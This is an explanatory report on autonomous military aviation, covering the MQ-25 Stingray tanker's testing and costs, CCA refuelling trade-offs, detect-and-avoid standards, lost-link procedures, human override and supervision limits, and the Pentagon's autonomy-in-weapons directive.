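T1 is a Boeing-owned prototype that first flew in 2019. On 4 June 2021 it refuelled an F/A-18 Super Hornet, and Forces News' *MQ-25 Stingray* describes this as the first time an unmanned aircraft refuelled another aircraft. The fighter's pilot first flew close behind T1, at times about six metres away, to check that the tanker was steady and the air behind it was manageable. T1 then extended its hose, and the pilot moved in and made contact.

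An E-2D, a propeller-driven radar aircraft, took fuel from T1 that August. An F-35C stealth fighter followed on 13 September, according to a photo caption in Defense Daily's *DoD Report Details MQ-25 Costs-Schedule Delays Due To Manufacturing Issues*. Testing three types was useful because aircraft with different shapes and engines respond differently to a tanker's wake and push the drogue in different ways.

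In all three trials, a human pilot connected the receiving aircraft to the tanker, a task NASA's software failed four times out of six. T1's record therefore provides little evidence about whether an unmanned aircraft could take fuel from the MQ-25 or any other tanker. It does show that an unmanned tanker can fly steadily enough for a trained pilot to connect, and an unmanned receiver would also need a steady tanker.

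T1's trials covered only a small part of the tanker's job. Both later trials took place at about 10,000 feet and 220 to 225 knots. The Super Hornet took a few hundred pounds of fuel on the first flight, while the Navy wants the MQ-25 to deliver at least 14,000 pounds at 500 nautical miles from the ship. T1 flew from land and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, lacked features of the later aircraft.

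### The MQ-25A so far

The Navy's version, the MQ-25A, first flew on 25 April 2026, from an airport in Illinois. The Navy had originally planned the flight for 2021. It lasted about two hours, and the Navy and Boeing described it rather differently.

*MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (DVIDS, 2026), the Navy's account, reports that Navy and Boeing pilots "controlled the aircraft" from a ground control station and put it through a series of manoeuvres and tests. Boeing (2026) emphasised that the aircraft taxied, took off, flew and landed "autonomously", but also wrote that the pilots sent it commands and then monitored it, and that it followed a predetermined mission plan. The accounts are consistent if people issued the instructions and the software worked the controls, which is automation in the ordinary sense. Neither account mentions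 refuelling.

The Navy announced on 19 May that it had approved initial production of the MQ-25A (DVIDS, *Navy’s MQ-25A Stingray secures Milestone C approval*, 2026). At the time of the approval, the aircraft had flown once, for two hours, with its landing gear down. It first raised and lowered the gear in the air on its second flight, which took place after the approval and used new software. *U.S. Navy’s MQ-25A Stingray Unmanned Tanker Completes Second Test Flight* (Satam, 2026) dates Boeing's announcement of that flight to 10 June, but the company post embedded in the article is dated 10 July.

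Tests in the autumn concentrated on communications and control:

- In early October, Comoglio (2026), in *Boeing MQ-25A Stingray MUM-T Software Demo Over Link 16*, reported that Boeing and the Navy had demonstrated software for teaming the MQ-25A with crewed aircraft, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Link 16 is the data network that many Western military aircraft already use.
- On 19 October the Navy announced that the carrier USS Ronald Reagan, under way in the Pacific, had connected to and controlled an MQ-25A more than 2,100 miles away by satellite. Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026) carries the announcement, which places the aircraft at Boeing's site in Illinois and does not mention a flight. It is better evidence for the data link than for the aircraft.

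The MQ-25A has yet to be tested at sea. Boeing told Shephard, in *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*, that trials at Patuxent River, the Navy's test base in Maryland, would include the precision landing system and operations in carrier-controlled airspace. In November 2026, Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reported that the Navy and Boeing were still preparing for the aircraft's first trip to a carrier.

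The first aircraft has so far done most of this work alone. Boeing moved the second to its final assembly site only in late October (Satam, 2026, *Boeing Moves Second MQ-25A Stingray Airframe to Illinois for Final Assembly*). A serious fault in the first could therefore halt flight testing for months.

### Building the tanker before the tests are finished

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Navy's Management of the MQ-25 Stingray Program* (2023) found that the Navy planned to approve production before receiving any production-representative aircraft (aircraft that match the design for service). The Navy also planned to declare the MQ-25 ready for operations before testing whether its crews could use it effectively. If those tests reveal a fault, the Navy may have to modify aircraft it has already paid for.

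The Navy argued that it needed the tanker urgently. Super Hornets currently refuel other carrier aircraft, which wears them out and keeps them from combat missions. The Navy also regarded the MQ-25 as a first step towards its goal of making 60% of each carrier's aircraft unmanned by 2040. Its other evidence came from T1, which shares its engine and landing gear with the MQ-25A, from a ground rig that tests the moving parts together, and from a laboratory that connects the aircraft's software with the control station.

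The DoD Inspector General accepted that this testing reduced the risk, but found that the programme had not verified, validated or accredited the computer simulations it used to develop the aircraft, meaning that nobody had formally checked they were good enough for the purpose. This matters particularly for a carrier aircraft, because T1's flights from land could not provide the missing evidence on take-offs and landings at sea.

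The Navy postponed the production decision from February 2023 to May 2026, so it could draw on a first flight when deciding. But testing and production still overlap. According to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the programme expects to acquire three production aircraft before it completes development testing in early 2028. It would then have 24 months to fix any serious problems before deciding on full-rate production.

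In September 2026 the Navy signed the first production contract, worth $562 million, for those three aircraft and for parts for three more. Military Times' *US Navy, Boeing ink first MQ-25A Stingray production contract* (2026) reports that the first deliveries are due in 2029. The risk is limited so far because this contract covers only three aircraft, while the Navy plans to have 67 operational aircraft in total, and Boeing should still be building the first three when development testing ends. If testers find a fault by early 2028, Boeing could correct it on the production line, although changing half-built aircraft is expensive too. The risk will grow if the Navy uses its options to buy eight more aircraft and testing is delayed again.

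The schedule for the Navy's refuelling drone has slipped often. Defense One's *Navy's drone refueler notches first flight* (2026) gives 2024 as the original date for initial operational capability, the point at which the Navy declares the first aircraft ready for use. The Pentagon now estimates 2029. The Congressional Research Service counts this as a four-year delay, implying an original date of 2025. GAO reports a delay of two and a half years, presumably because it measures from a later schedule.

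Most of the causes officials give for the delays have little to do with autonomy. GAO lists difficulties in building the first test aircraft, such as wire testing and vibration monitoring, and in getting parts approved. A machinists' strike from August to November 2025 delayed the test aircraft production line by an estimated seven months. The control station's software also took longer to integrate than planned, which raised costs, and Boeing was still developing the aircraft's software in January 2026. Refuelling has not been the main obstacle so far either, but most of the testing that could expose problems with autonomy or refuelling is still to come.

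The programme does not expect to complete its cybersecurity tests until October 2028, more than two years after the first flight. GAO treats this mainly as a cost risk, because fixing a weakness is more expensive once production has started. It also matters for safety, because the aircraft takes its commands by satellite and fighters fly a few metres behind it. Pentagon policy at the time of the review recommended doing these tests during development.

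#### What the tanker costs

The Pentagon estimated in April 2026 that the programme would cost $19.4 billion, or $255.8 million per aircraft. GAO's estimate was $16.6 billion, or about $218 million per aircraft, which was 4% more than a year earlier. GAO's figure excludes military construction, but that can explain only part of the gap, since the Inspector General's 2023 audit put construction at about $750 million. The rest may be due to inflation, as GAO's figures are in fiscal 2025 dollars.

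Both figures include development costs and are averaged over all 76 planned aircraft, nine of which are for testing. They are therefore much higher than the cost of building one more MQ-25A. That cost has been unusually hard to establish because the fixed-price development contract did not give the Navy data on Boeing's actual spending.

The Inspector General described the MQ-25A as designed to carry more fuel over longer distances than the Super Hornet. The Congressional Research Service puts the required delivery at roughly the capacity of a Super Hornet fitted as a tanker, and below that of earlier Navy tankers. On those figures, the main benefit of the MQ-25A is that it frees fighters for other work, rather than that it supplies extra fuel. This benefit depends on how reliably it flies, because commanders who can't trust a carrier's unmanned tankers will keep some Super Hornets in reserve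 for refuelling.

### Will Collaborative Combat Aircraft take fuel in flight?

The two prototypes for the first batch of CCA, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, cannot refuel in the air as built. Air Force officials have discussed refuelling for a later batch, Increment 2, but have treated it as an option to weigh against cost, not a settled requirement. A CCA that took fuel would be an unmanned receiver, so the closest precedent is the X-47B's single reported transfer in 2015, not the MQ-25 trials, which tested an unmanned tanker.

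Refuelling equipment adds weight, plumbing, sensors and software to an aircraft that the Air Force wants to buy in large numbers. The Air Force has mentioned a price of roughly $25 million to $30 million each for the first batch, about a third of the price of an F-35. Money spent on refuelling could buy more jets instead. The better choice depends largely on how far the jets have to fly.

Suppose refuelling adds 10% to a jet's price, so the same money buys 100 jets that can refuel or 110 that can't. Each jet has fuel for four hours, and one refuelling adds three. If the target area is 90 minutes from base, a jet that can't refuel spends one of its four hours on station, while a jet that refuels once spends four of its seven hours there. If we ignore time on the ground, an average of 57 of the 100 jets that refuel are on station, compared with 27 or 28 of the 110 that can't.

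If the base is only 20 minutes away, the larger fleet keeps about 92 on station and the smaller one about 90, so the extra equipment is slightly wasteful. Refuelling is therefore much more valuable in the Pacific, where safe bases may be far from the fighting, than in a theatre with airfields close to the front. An alternative there would be to operate the jets from small, scattered airstrips closer to the target. In the July 2026 exercise at Creech Air Force Base, crews practised some of the skills this would require.

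The calculation leaves out the cost of the tankers, which could change the answer. Crewed tankers are valuable, hard to defend and already in demand from fighters and bombers. A hundred extra receivers could take fuel away from aircraft that need it more, and planners would have to bring the tankers close enough to the fighting to be useful. The Navy's unmanned tanker, the MQ-25A, could reduce the danger to crews, but it carries a hose and drogue, so it could refuel only a CCA fitted with a probe. Most Air Force tankers rely mainly on the boom. A boom socket would suit those tankers and make the receiver's flying easier, but it would rule out refuelling from the MQ-25A.

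If commanders plan to send these jets on dangerous missions and expect to lose many of them early, each set of refuelling equipment will get little use before it is destroyed. A fleet that flies long patrols for years would get much more use out of the equipment, and would also give the software far more practice at connecting.

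## How would self-managing aircraft share the sky with others?

Air traffic controllers keep many aircraft apart, but pilots remain responsible for avoiding collisions. US federal rule 14 CFR 91.113 requires everyone operating an aircraft to watch for others and avoid them whenever the weather is clear enough. A pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft unless "well clear" of it. The rule sets no distance for "well clear" because it relies on the pilot's judgement.

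An aircraft with nobody on board can't meet this duty as written. Its pilot sits in a ground control station, possibly on another continent, and sees only what the cameras send back. A camera meant for studying the ground has a narrow field of view, and if the data link fails, the pilot sees nothing. The usual substitute was a human observer in a chase aircraft or on the ground, which is reasonable for a short test but impractical for a 20-hour patrol.

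In its 2009 Flight Plan, the U.S. Air Force admitted that no standard existed for an electronic replacement and that nobody had defined how much risk would be acceptable. There is now a detailed equipment standard, but the acceptable level of risk is less settled.

### From no standard to an approved one

Little had changed two years later, when the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) complained that the rules were too ambiguous for planners to know whether their aircraft complied, although some might already be safe enough. It also warned that the technology needed to satisfy the see-and-avoid rule would make the aircraft less affordable.

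RTCA, a US body that writes technical standards for aviation, published its first detect-and-avoid standard, DO-365, in May 2017. According to the committee's terms of reference (RTCA, 2026), the first phase covered aircraft on their way to and from high-altitude airspace, where controllers direct all traffic. Later editions added take-off, landing and longer flights at lower heights. The standard still does not cover taxiing, the visual traffic circuit around an airport, or small unmanned aircraft below 400 feet.

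The latest version is a March 2025 amendment to the 2022 edition. The FAA signed an equipment order based on it in February 2026, nearly 17 years after the Flight Plan (FAA, 2026). The same order covers ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose own standard dates from December 2020. RTCA expected to publish the next revision in December 2026, and the FAA still listed it as in progress in June (FAA, 2026).

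RTCA's committee wrote much of *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022) before anyone had worked out how safe the result needed to be. The standard acknowledges that some members doubted whether equipment without a separate collision avoidance function would be safe enough. Members also objected that they had no formal safety analysis to guide them and no overall performance target from which to derive detailed requirements. The FAA set up an internal panel to analyse the risk while the committee was still writing. This approach was workable, but it makes the standard better evidence of what equipment can do than of how much risk the public should accept.

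### From sensing to manoeuvring

Detect and avoid starts with sensing other aircraft. "Cooperative" aircraft, which report their own position, are easy to find. Some use a system called ADS-B to broadcast their position and velocity by radio, while others carry a transponder that replies to radio signals. A glider may have neither device, and any device can fail, so the unmanned aircraft also needs a radar, a camera or help from a radar on the ground.

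Serres, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, simulated at least a million encounters for each scenario to support the FAA's safety assessment of the detect-and-avoid standard. The simulated airborne radar covered 110 degrees to either side and 15 degrees up and down. This left a wide gap behind the aircraft, but an overtaking pilot must keep clear.

The software next joins successive readings into a track, an estimate of where each aircraft is and how it is moving. Height is the least accurate part of a radar track. An angular error of one degree makes the height of an aircraft four nautical miles away uncertain by about 420 feet. Turning is therefore safer than climbing or descending when only radar can detect the other aircraft.

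The software predicts conflicts by projecting both aircraft's paths forward and calculating which headings and altitudes would bring them too close together. The standard's reference algorithm, DAIDALUS, displays these to the pilot as bands to avoid.

Under the first standard, alerts come in stages. A corrective alert comes about 55 seconds before the aircraft would stop being well clear, which gives the pilot time to agree a change with the controller. A warning comes about 25 seconds before, when the pilot should manoeuvre at once and tell the controller afterwards.

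Finally, the pilot chooses a manoeuvre and sends it over the data link, or a more automated system starts it by itself. In Serres and colleagues' simulations near airports, increasing the system's own delay from four seconds to five raised the risk of a near-collision by about 60%, not counting the pilot's reaction time.

### How far is "well clear"?

A computer needs numbers where the law relies on judgement. The 2021 edition of the standard, which Serres and colleagues used, gives three sets of numbers.

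| Situation | Time | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, cooperative aircraft | 35 seconds | 4,000 ft | 450 ft |
| En route, non-cooperative aircraft | None | 2,200 ft | 450 ft |
| Near an airport | None | 1,500 ft | 450 ft |

The often-quoted figures of 35 seconds, 4,000 feet and 450 feet are therefore only one case. The FAA's *Air-to-Air Radar (ATAR) for Traffic Surveillance* (2025), a draft of the radar order that the agency signed in 2026, also distinguishes between cooperative and non-cooperative aircraft. The draft takes its en route definition from the 2025 amendment.

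In the cooperative case, an aircraft stops being well clear when three things are true together. The height difference is 450 feet or less, the predicted miss distance is 4,000 feet or less, and the aircraft are either already within 4,000 feet horizontally or within 35 seconds of each other. The standard measures the time with a modified formula:

τ = (*r*² − *D*²) / (*r* × *v*)

Here *r* is the horizontal distance, *v* is the closing speed and *D* is 4,000 feet, or 0.66 nautical miles.

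Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at a combined 400 knots. In 35 seconds they cover about 3.9 nautical miles, and the modified formula puts the boundary slightly further out, at 4.0. The modification matters much more when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 20 knots, the gap shrinks by only 0.19 nautical miles in 35 seconds, so a boundary based on time alone would be dangerously close if either aircraft turned. The modified formula puts it at 0.76.

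At 400 knots, the corrective alert would come at about 10 nautical miles and the warning at 6.8. ADS-B can detect aircraft at those distances, but the airborne radar in the simulations could not. The version for a medium-sized aircraft detected large aircraft at 4.6 nautical miles and smaller ones only when they were closer. The smaller boundary for non-cooperative aircraft makes such a radar usable, but still leaves little time to manoeuvre. At 400 knots, an aircraft detected at 4.6 nautical miles is 41 seconds from collision. The FAA's draft allows 25 seconds between detection and the start of the manoeuvre, which leaves about 13 seconds before the other aircraft crosses the 2,200-foot boundary. A turn of three degrees per second would change the heading by less than 40 degrees in that time.

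The FAA draft also includes a type of radar for ACAS Xu with a normal delay of 10 seconds, presumably because software can react sooner than a distant pilot. At the same closing speed, saving 15 seconds reduces the range the radar needs by about 1.7 nautical miles. A shorter-range radar can be lighter, which is a strong practical reason to let the aircraft avoid others by itself.

### Ground radar, airborne sensors and ACAS Xu

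Ground radar suits take-off and landing, where reflections from the terrain interfere with most airborne radars. The US Department of Defense pointed out in 2011 that it can also help small aircraft for which other ways of avoiding traffic would cost too much. But it covers only a fixed area, and its information has to reach the aircraft or its pilot by radio.

In the simulations, ground radar worked reasonably well at the accuracy the standard requires, and doubling its horizontal error made little difference. Vertical error mattered far more. The permitted vertical error has a standard deviation of about 225 feet, half the vertical distance for well clear. When Serres and colleagues tripled this error, encounters with cooperative aircraft became more dangerous with the system than without it. In separate tests with non-cooperative aircraft, allowing only turns reduced the harm.

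Airborne sensors travel with the aircraft, so they are more useful over the sea or in a country without suitable radar. The best results came from ADS-B. For a medium-sized unmanned aircraft, the system reduced near-collisions with cooperative aircraft by roughly 90%. It was much less successful at keeping the aircraft well clear, preventing only about half of the violations.

For every 1,000 near-collisions without the system, there were about 100 with it, and the avoidance manoeuvres caused more than 50 of those. The system is clearly worthwhile overall, but this means that unnecessary manoeuvres are a safety problem as well as a nuisance.

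These figures probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. Each simulation involved only two aircraft, and the equipment never failed. Serres and colleagues also excluded the roughly 4% of near-airport encounters with alerts in which the software found no safe height, because they did not expect this to happen in service. However, the second aircraft had no collision avoidance system, which made the test harder than many real encounters.

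ACAS Xu's developers calculated in advance an expected penalty for each manoeuvre in a vast number of situations, allowing for uncertainty about what both aircraft will do. In flight, the software looks up the situation and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty, rather than projecting the current paths forward. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near-collision and 20 for any turn. If flying straight on has a 1% chance of a near-collision and turning right has a 0.1% chance, the expected penalties are 100 and 30, so the aircraft turns. If flying straight on has only a 0.2% chance, its expected penalty is 20 and the aircraft keeps flying straight. The ratio between the two penalties reflects a human judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one near-collision.

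Marston's *ACAS-Xu Initial Self-Separation Flight Tests* documents a series of ACAS Xu flight trials at Edwards Air Force Base in November and December 2014. After three more series of detect-and-avoid tests, NASA flew its unmanned aircraft Ikhana through ordinary US airspace in June 2018 without a chase aircraft (NASA, 2018). The flight was an important step in getting permission, but a single flight provides very little evidence about collision risk because close encounters are rare.

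Avoiding other aircraft remains difficult near airports. In 2026, under an FAA contract, Reliable Robotics used an autonomous Cessna Caravan, a civil aircraft, to stage encounters around a Californian airport's traffic pattern. AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026) reports that ACAS X, the family of systems to which ACAS Xu belongs, behaved differently in terminal airspace. Serres and colleagues did not simulate ACAS Xu, so their results do not show whether ACAS Xu is safer than the reference algorithm.

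### Who manoeuvres when the link is lost?

While the data link works, the remote pilot normally decides how to avoid other traffic, consulting the controller if there is time. Serres and colleagues assumed that the link would be available 99.9% of the time, with a gap of about three seconds every 50 minutes. They judged a three-second gap acceptable because it raised the risk by less than 25%, a limit they took from an earlier study as a rough guide rather than from an agreed level of safety. The risk rose sharply once gaps exceeded 10 seconds.

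If the link stays down, the pilot cannot manoeuvre the aircraft. A system that only advises the pilot is then useless, and so is ground radar if its data goes to the control station. An aircraft with ACAS Xu can carry out an avoidance manoeuvre by itself, so automatic avoidance is most valuable when nobody can supervise it.

Controllers need to know what a self-managing aircraft will do next. In US airspace, an unmanned aircraft can set its transponder to code 7400 to show that it has lost its control link, and the operator can telephone the control centre to confirm the stored route. Controllers then clear other traffic out of the way. In simulator trials, controllers preferred the unmanned aircraft to return to its approved lost-link height after avoiding another aircraft, because this caused fewer new conflicts and less work.

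Mission autonomy software could undermine this arrangement by choosing a shorter or safer way home than the stored route. The controller would not know about the change and might already have sent other aircraft into that airspace. For civil airspace, it seems better to let the software leave the stored route only to avoid an immediate danger, even if this wastes fuel. Aircraft also do not always follow their stored instructions. In 2010, a Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its link and strayed into restricted airspace near Washington.

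In 2011, the Department of Defense planned to standardise what its aircraft do after losing the control link, the radio or the ability to detect other traffic. RTCA published guidance on lost-link behaviour in June 2023. In its March 2026 report, the FAA listed that guidance for use in "issue papers", which cover individual projects, and had no general order based on it. Controllers may therefore have to handle aircraft that respond differently to the same failure.

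### War zones and carriers

In a war zone, a control centre usually keeps aircraft apart by giving them separate blocks of airspace, each with boundaries, a height band and a time limit. An unmanned aircraft might have everything between 18,000 and 20,000 feet over a town until noon. The method suits self-managing aircraft because they can plan freely inside the block without endangering anyone outside. But it wastes airspace, since nobody else can use the block even when the aircraft is in one corner of it.

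The U.S. Air Force noted in 2009 that its procedures assumed uncontested airspace. Against a capable enemy, crews may switch off the broadcasts that make their aircraft easy to detect, which makes friendly aircraft non-cooperative. A radar that looks for traffic also reveals its own position, and jamming satellite navigation makes it harder for an aircraft to tell whether it is still inside its block. Civil detect-and-avoid equipment therefore loses much of its best information in contested airspace, where military aircraft may need it most.

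Some military flying also deliberately breaks the civil definition of well clear. A receiver waiting six metres behind a drogue, or a CCA in close formation with a fighter, would set off continuous warnings. The software needs an exception for the tanker or fighter while still avoiding all other aircraft, and it has to cancel the exception when the two separate. The Air Force expected collision-avoidance technology to also help with formation flying, which is plausible because both depend on accurate tracks.

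Around an aircraft carrier, controllers rely on timing as well as distance. At night or in bad weather, returning aircraft wait behind the ship, typically stacked 1,000 feet apart, and begin their approaches about a minute apart. At 150 knots, a one-minute gap is 2.5 nautical miles, and an aircraft that leaves 20 seconds early to save fuel cuts the gap ahead of it by a third. An unmanned tanker therefore has to keep to its approach time and ask for a change if it is short of fuel. The Navy is still preparing to test the MQ-25A in carrier-controlled airspace.

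#### When many aircraft replan at once

Ten aircraft can meet in 45 pairs, and 50 aircraft in 1,225. Tests with two aircraft at a time, like the simulations above, do not reveal chain reactions in which avoiding one aircraft creates a conflict with another.

Aircraft that share their plans can still choose conflicting routes if they replan at the same time. Suppose a storm closes the corridor to a tanker, and 12 aircraft each look for a new route. Each checks its route against the others' current plans, which leave the only gap in the storm empty, so all 12 choose the gap. Their new plans conflict, even though each was safe when the software made it.

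A control centre could approve the changes one by one. If a controller needs 30 seconds for each, the last of 12 aircraft waits six minutes, during which it flies 40 nautical miles at 400 knots. Software could do this much faster by letting each aircraft reserve a stretch of airspace for a particular time, so that the next one plans around it. Commanders would still have to set priorities, such as putting the aircraft with the least fuel first.

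A reservation system depends on communications, so it needs a fallback. In the simplest one, an aircraft that cannot confirm its reservation stays in its existing block or leaves by a route that the control centre has kept empty. This is less efficient, but it still works if jamming cuts off several aircraft at once.

### What the rules allow in 2026

The US military approves the airworthiness of its own aircraft and sets its pilots' qualifications, but it needs the FAA's cooperation to fly among civil traffic. In 2011 the Department of Defense reported that it could fly unmanned aircraft outside restricted and similar areas only with a temporary FAA authorisation. A 2007 agreement made limited exceptions for small unmanned aircraft below 1,200 feet and for airspace under sole military control around bases. This basic arrangement still seems to apply.

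| Airspace | What a military unmanned aircraft may do |
|---|---|
| US restricted areas | Fly under military control, apart from civil traffic |
| Military-controlled airspace around US bases | Fly under agreements with the FAA |
| Other US airspace | Fly with an FAA authorisation, under its conditions |
| International airspace | Fly with "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft |
| European countries | Fly with permission from each country, under national conditions |

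The February 2026 equipment order doesn't change this by itself. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems* quotes the head of Reliable Robotics, who welcomed it and a companion radar order as a framework for certifying his company's system. Manufacturers now have a defined test to pass, but the FAA's draft radar order required them to state that installing the equipment "requires separate approval". Permission to fly is separate from both the equipment and installation approvals.

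The CCA flight from Nevada to Florida in December presumably needed special clearances. These jets still seem far from the Pentagon's 2005 goal of "file and fly".

European Union aviation law generally excludes aircraft on military service, so each member state decides what its own and visiting military aircraft may do. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, a military aircraft also needs permission to enter another country's airspace. A flight across three countries may therefore have to meet three sets of conditions, which often include a reserved corridor.

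According to sUAS News' *ED-271A* (2024), Europe's own detect-and-avoid standard covers remotely piloted aircraft in the "certified" category, the civil category for the highest-risk operations. It applies to flights under instrument rules in all the main classes of airspace. A defence ministry could use it to show that an aircraft is safe enough to fly outside reserved corridors, but national authorities would still have to agree.

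## Who can still intervene when the aircraft manages itself?

In its 2009 plan, the U.S. Air Force promised that a supervisor could override the aircraft. The override is a message sent over a data link, and the Air Force admitted in the same plan that nobody could guarantee that link. Even with a perfect link, the supervisor needs enough time to act and must understand the aircraft's behaviour well enough to know when another action would be better.

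### Where an override fails

A link that works 99.9% of the time can still fail much more often when somebody needs to intervene, because interruptions are not spread evenly. An enemy jams the link where the fighting is, which is also where people are most likely to want to step in. Suppose the link is down for 0.1% of flying time, but a fifth of the moments when somebody needs to intervene fall within that time. The override then fails one time in five.

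An operator may be too slow to intervene even when the link works. A signal relayed by a high-orbit communications satellite takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, so receiving a picture from the aircraft and sending a command back takes at least half a second. Suppose the operator needs another four seconds to notice a problem and decide what to do. During refuelling, a receiver closing at 0.5 metres per second would move 2.25 metres in those 4.5 seconds. NASA's drogue began to move aside when the fighter was about 2.4 metres away, so an order to back off would arrive with about 15 centimetres of that distance left. The same delay hardly matters if the aircraft is 10 minutes from closed airspace.

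Lack of understanding is harder to spot, because an operator with a good link and plenty of time can still make things worse. In the earlier planning example, the safer plan sent aircraft B to the tanker before it watched the road. An operator who saw B leave the port for the tanker might reasonably think it was off task and order it to the road. The override would work, but B would then reach the tanker with too little fuel to get home if the hose jammed.

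An aircraft also can't simply stop in flight. If the mission software is switched off, the flight control software keeps the aircraft circling and burning fuel until somebody supplies another plan. Manual control is a weak fallback because it needs the communications link too.

One way to limit the aircraft when the link fails is to give it permissions that expire. For example, it might be allowed to patrol an area until noon, then have to leave unless someone renews the permission. An ordinary override depends on the link, so losing the link leaves people less able to stop the aircraft, whereas permissions that expire still restrict it. This works well for using weapons and entering dangerous airspace, but badly for anything the aircraft must do to survive, such as avoiding other traffic or finding a runway. People have to set the rules for those actions before take-off.

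### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

Multi-aircraft control makes time and understanding scarcer, because the supervisor has to share them out. Researchers who study robots estimate the limit with a measure called fan-out, which the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich set out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003):

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

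Neglect time is how long an aircraft can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore acceptable performance. If these are 12 minutes and 3 minutes, each aircraft needs 3 minutes of attention in every 15, so one operator can manage five. If bad weather or an enemy cuts the neglect time to 3 minutes, each aircraft needs attention half the time and one operator can manage only two. An operator already supervising five would then have 15 minutes of work in every 6 minutes.

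The formula gives a maximum, and a crew should stay well below it. Five aircraft would occupy every minute of the operator's shift, leaving no time to talk to the commander. Four would take up 80% of the time and three 60%. The formula also assumes that the aircraft need help at different times. If all five need help at once, the last waits 12 minutes. In the planning example, one aircraft had only five minutes of spare flying time after a corridor closed.

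Later versions add the waiting. In one of them, the operator's capacity is

neglect time / (interaction time + queueing time + time lost to poor awareness) + 1

The last term covers the time when an aircraft needs help but the operator hasn't noticed. One minute of queueing and two minutes of lost awareness reduce capacity from five aircraft to three in the quiet case, and from two to one in the busy case, where there is then no gain over an ordinary crew.

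Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell tested the effect in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), using a simulation based on data from experiments with operators. Including the waiting cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%, and loss of awareness was the main cause. When they modelled a highly automated system in which the operator steps in only when something goes wrong, capacity still fell by 36%. Designers of self-managing aircraft have roughly this arrangement in mind. Software that rarely needs help shortens the queue, but it also gives the operator fewer reasons to keep track of each aircraft.

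Automation can still help a great deal. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one and with two unmanned aircraft. Some pilots had spoken alerts about faults, some had an autopilot, and some had neither. Both aids improved overall performance, and the autopilot also helped pilots search for targets. But the autopilot only had to fly the aircraft. A pilot can tell fairly quickly whether an aircraft is on course, but needs much longer to judge whether a plan for five aircraft is good.

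In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Bondar and Mande report that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike currently takes three to six people for one small drone. Some of them prepare the explosive or decide whether to attack, so they would still be needed if the drone flew itself. Manufacturers, by contrast, advertise teams of aircraft under a single operator. That may be realistic in quiet periods, but it is more useful to know how many aircraft the operator can manage when several are in trouble at once.

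### Trusting the software too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. People may miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, or follow a wrong recommendation that other evidence contradicts.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured two errors people make when using automated aids in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students did a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed only 3% of those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although reliable gauges in front of them showed it was wrong.

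Students in a simple simulator are a poor substitute for trained crews, but training does not seem to remove the problem. In a similar test that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, 25 airline pilots missed more than half of the automation failures. Neither experiment involved mission planning, so the same percentages shouldn't be assumed there, though the effect probably runs in the same direction.

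Better software is harder to supervise in this way. If 98 plans in 100 are sound, an operator who approves everything is right 98% of the time and gets hardly any practice at finding the faulty ones. Displaying the plan's tightest margin and what changed since the last version would be more useful than showing the operator more data, which is unlikely to help much. Trainers can also slip faulty plans into exercises and count how many the crews catch.

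Asking people to approve every plan can give a false sense of security. A reviewer who has eight seconds per plan and has never seen a bad one adds little protection, even though the system meets the definition of having a human in the loop.

### What the Pentagon's weapons directive requires

Directive 3000.09 is the main US rule on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to a March briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The revision clarified the wording and who was responsible for what. The directive sets requirements for building and using weapons but doesn't ban any particular one, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

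The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article from the online law and security forum Just Security, notes that the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The requirement doesn't mean that a person must control the weapon constantly.

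Other, more specific parts require a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. The controls must show trained operators what the system will do and what they have to do themselves, and give them a clear way to switch functions on and off. These requirements are sensible for any self-managing aircraft.

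The directive's strictest requirement is a senior review of autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's policy and research chiefs and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. It needs approval again before it enters service, with the acquisition chief replacing the research chief. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, needs no senior review.

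This process mostly doesn't cover planning, navigation and refuelling, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous", and any system that isn't a weapon. The table shows how the directive's text applies to some likely cases, although officials might classify the borderline ones differently.

| Case | Does the directive apply? | Is a senior review required? |
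|---|---|---|
| An unarmed MQ-25A that plans its own orbit | No | No |
| Headquarters software that proposes routes and refuelling times | Probably not | No |
| An armed CCA that attacks only targets a person selected | Yes | No |
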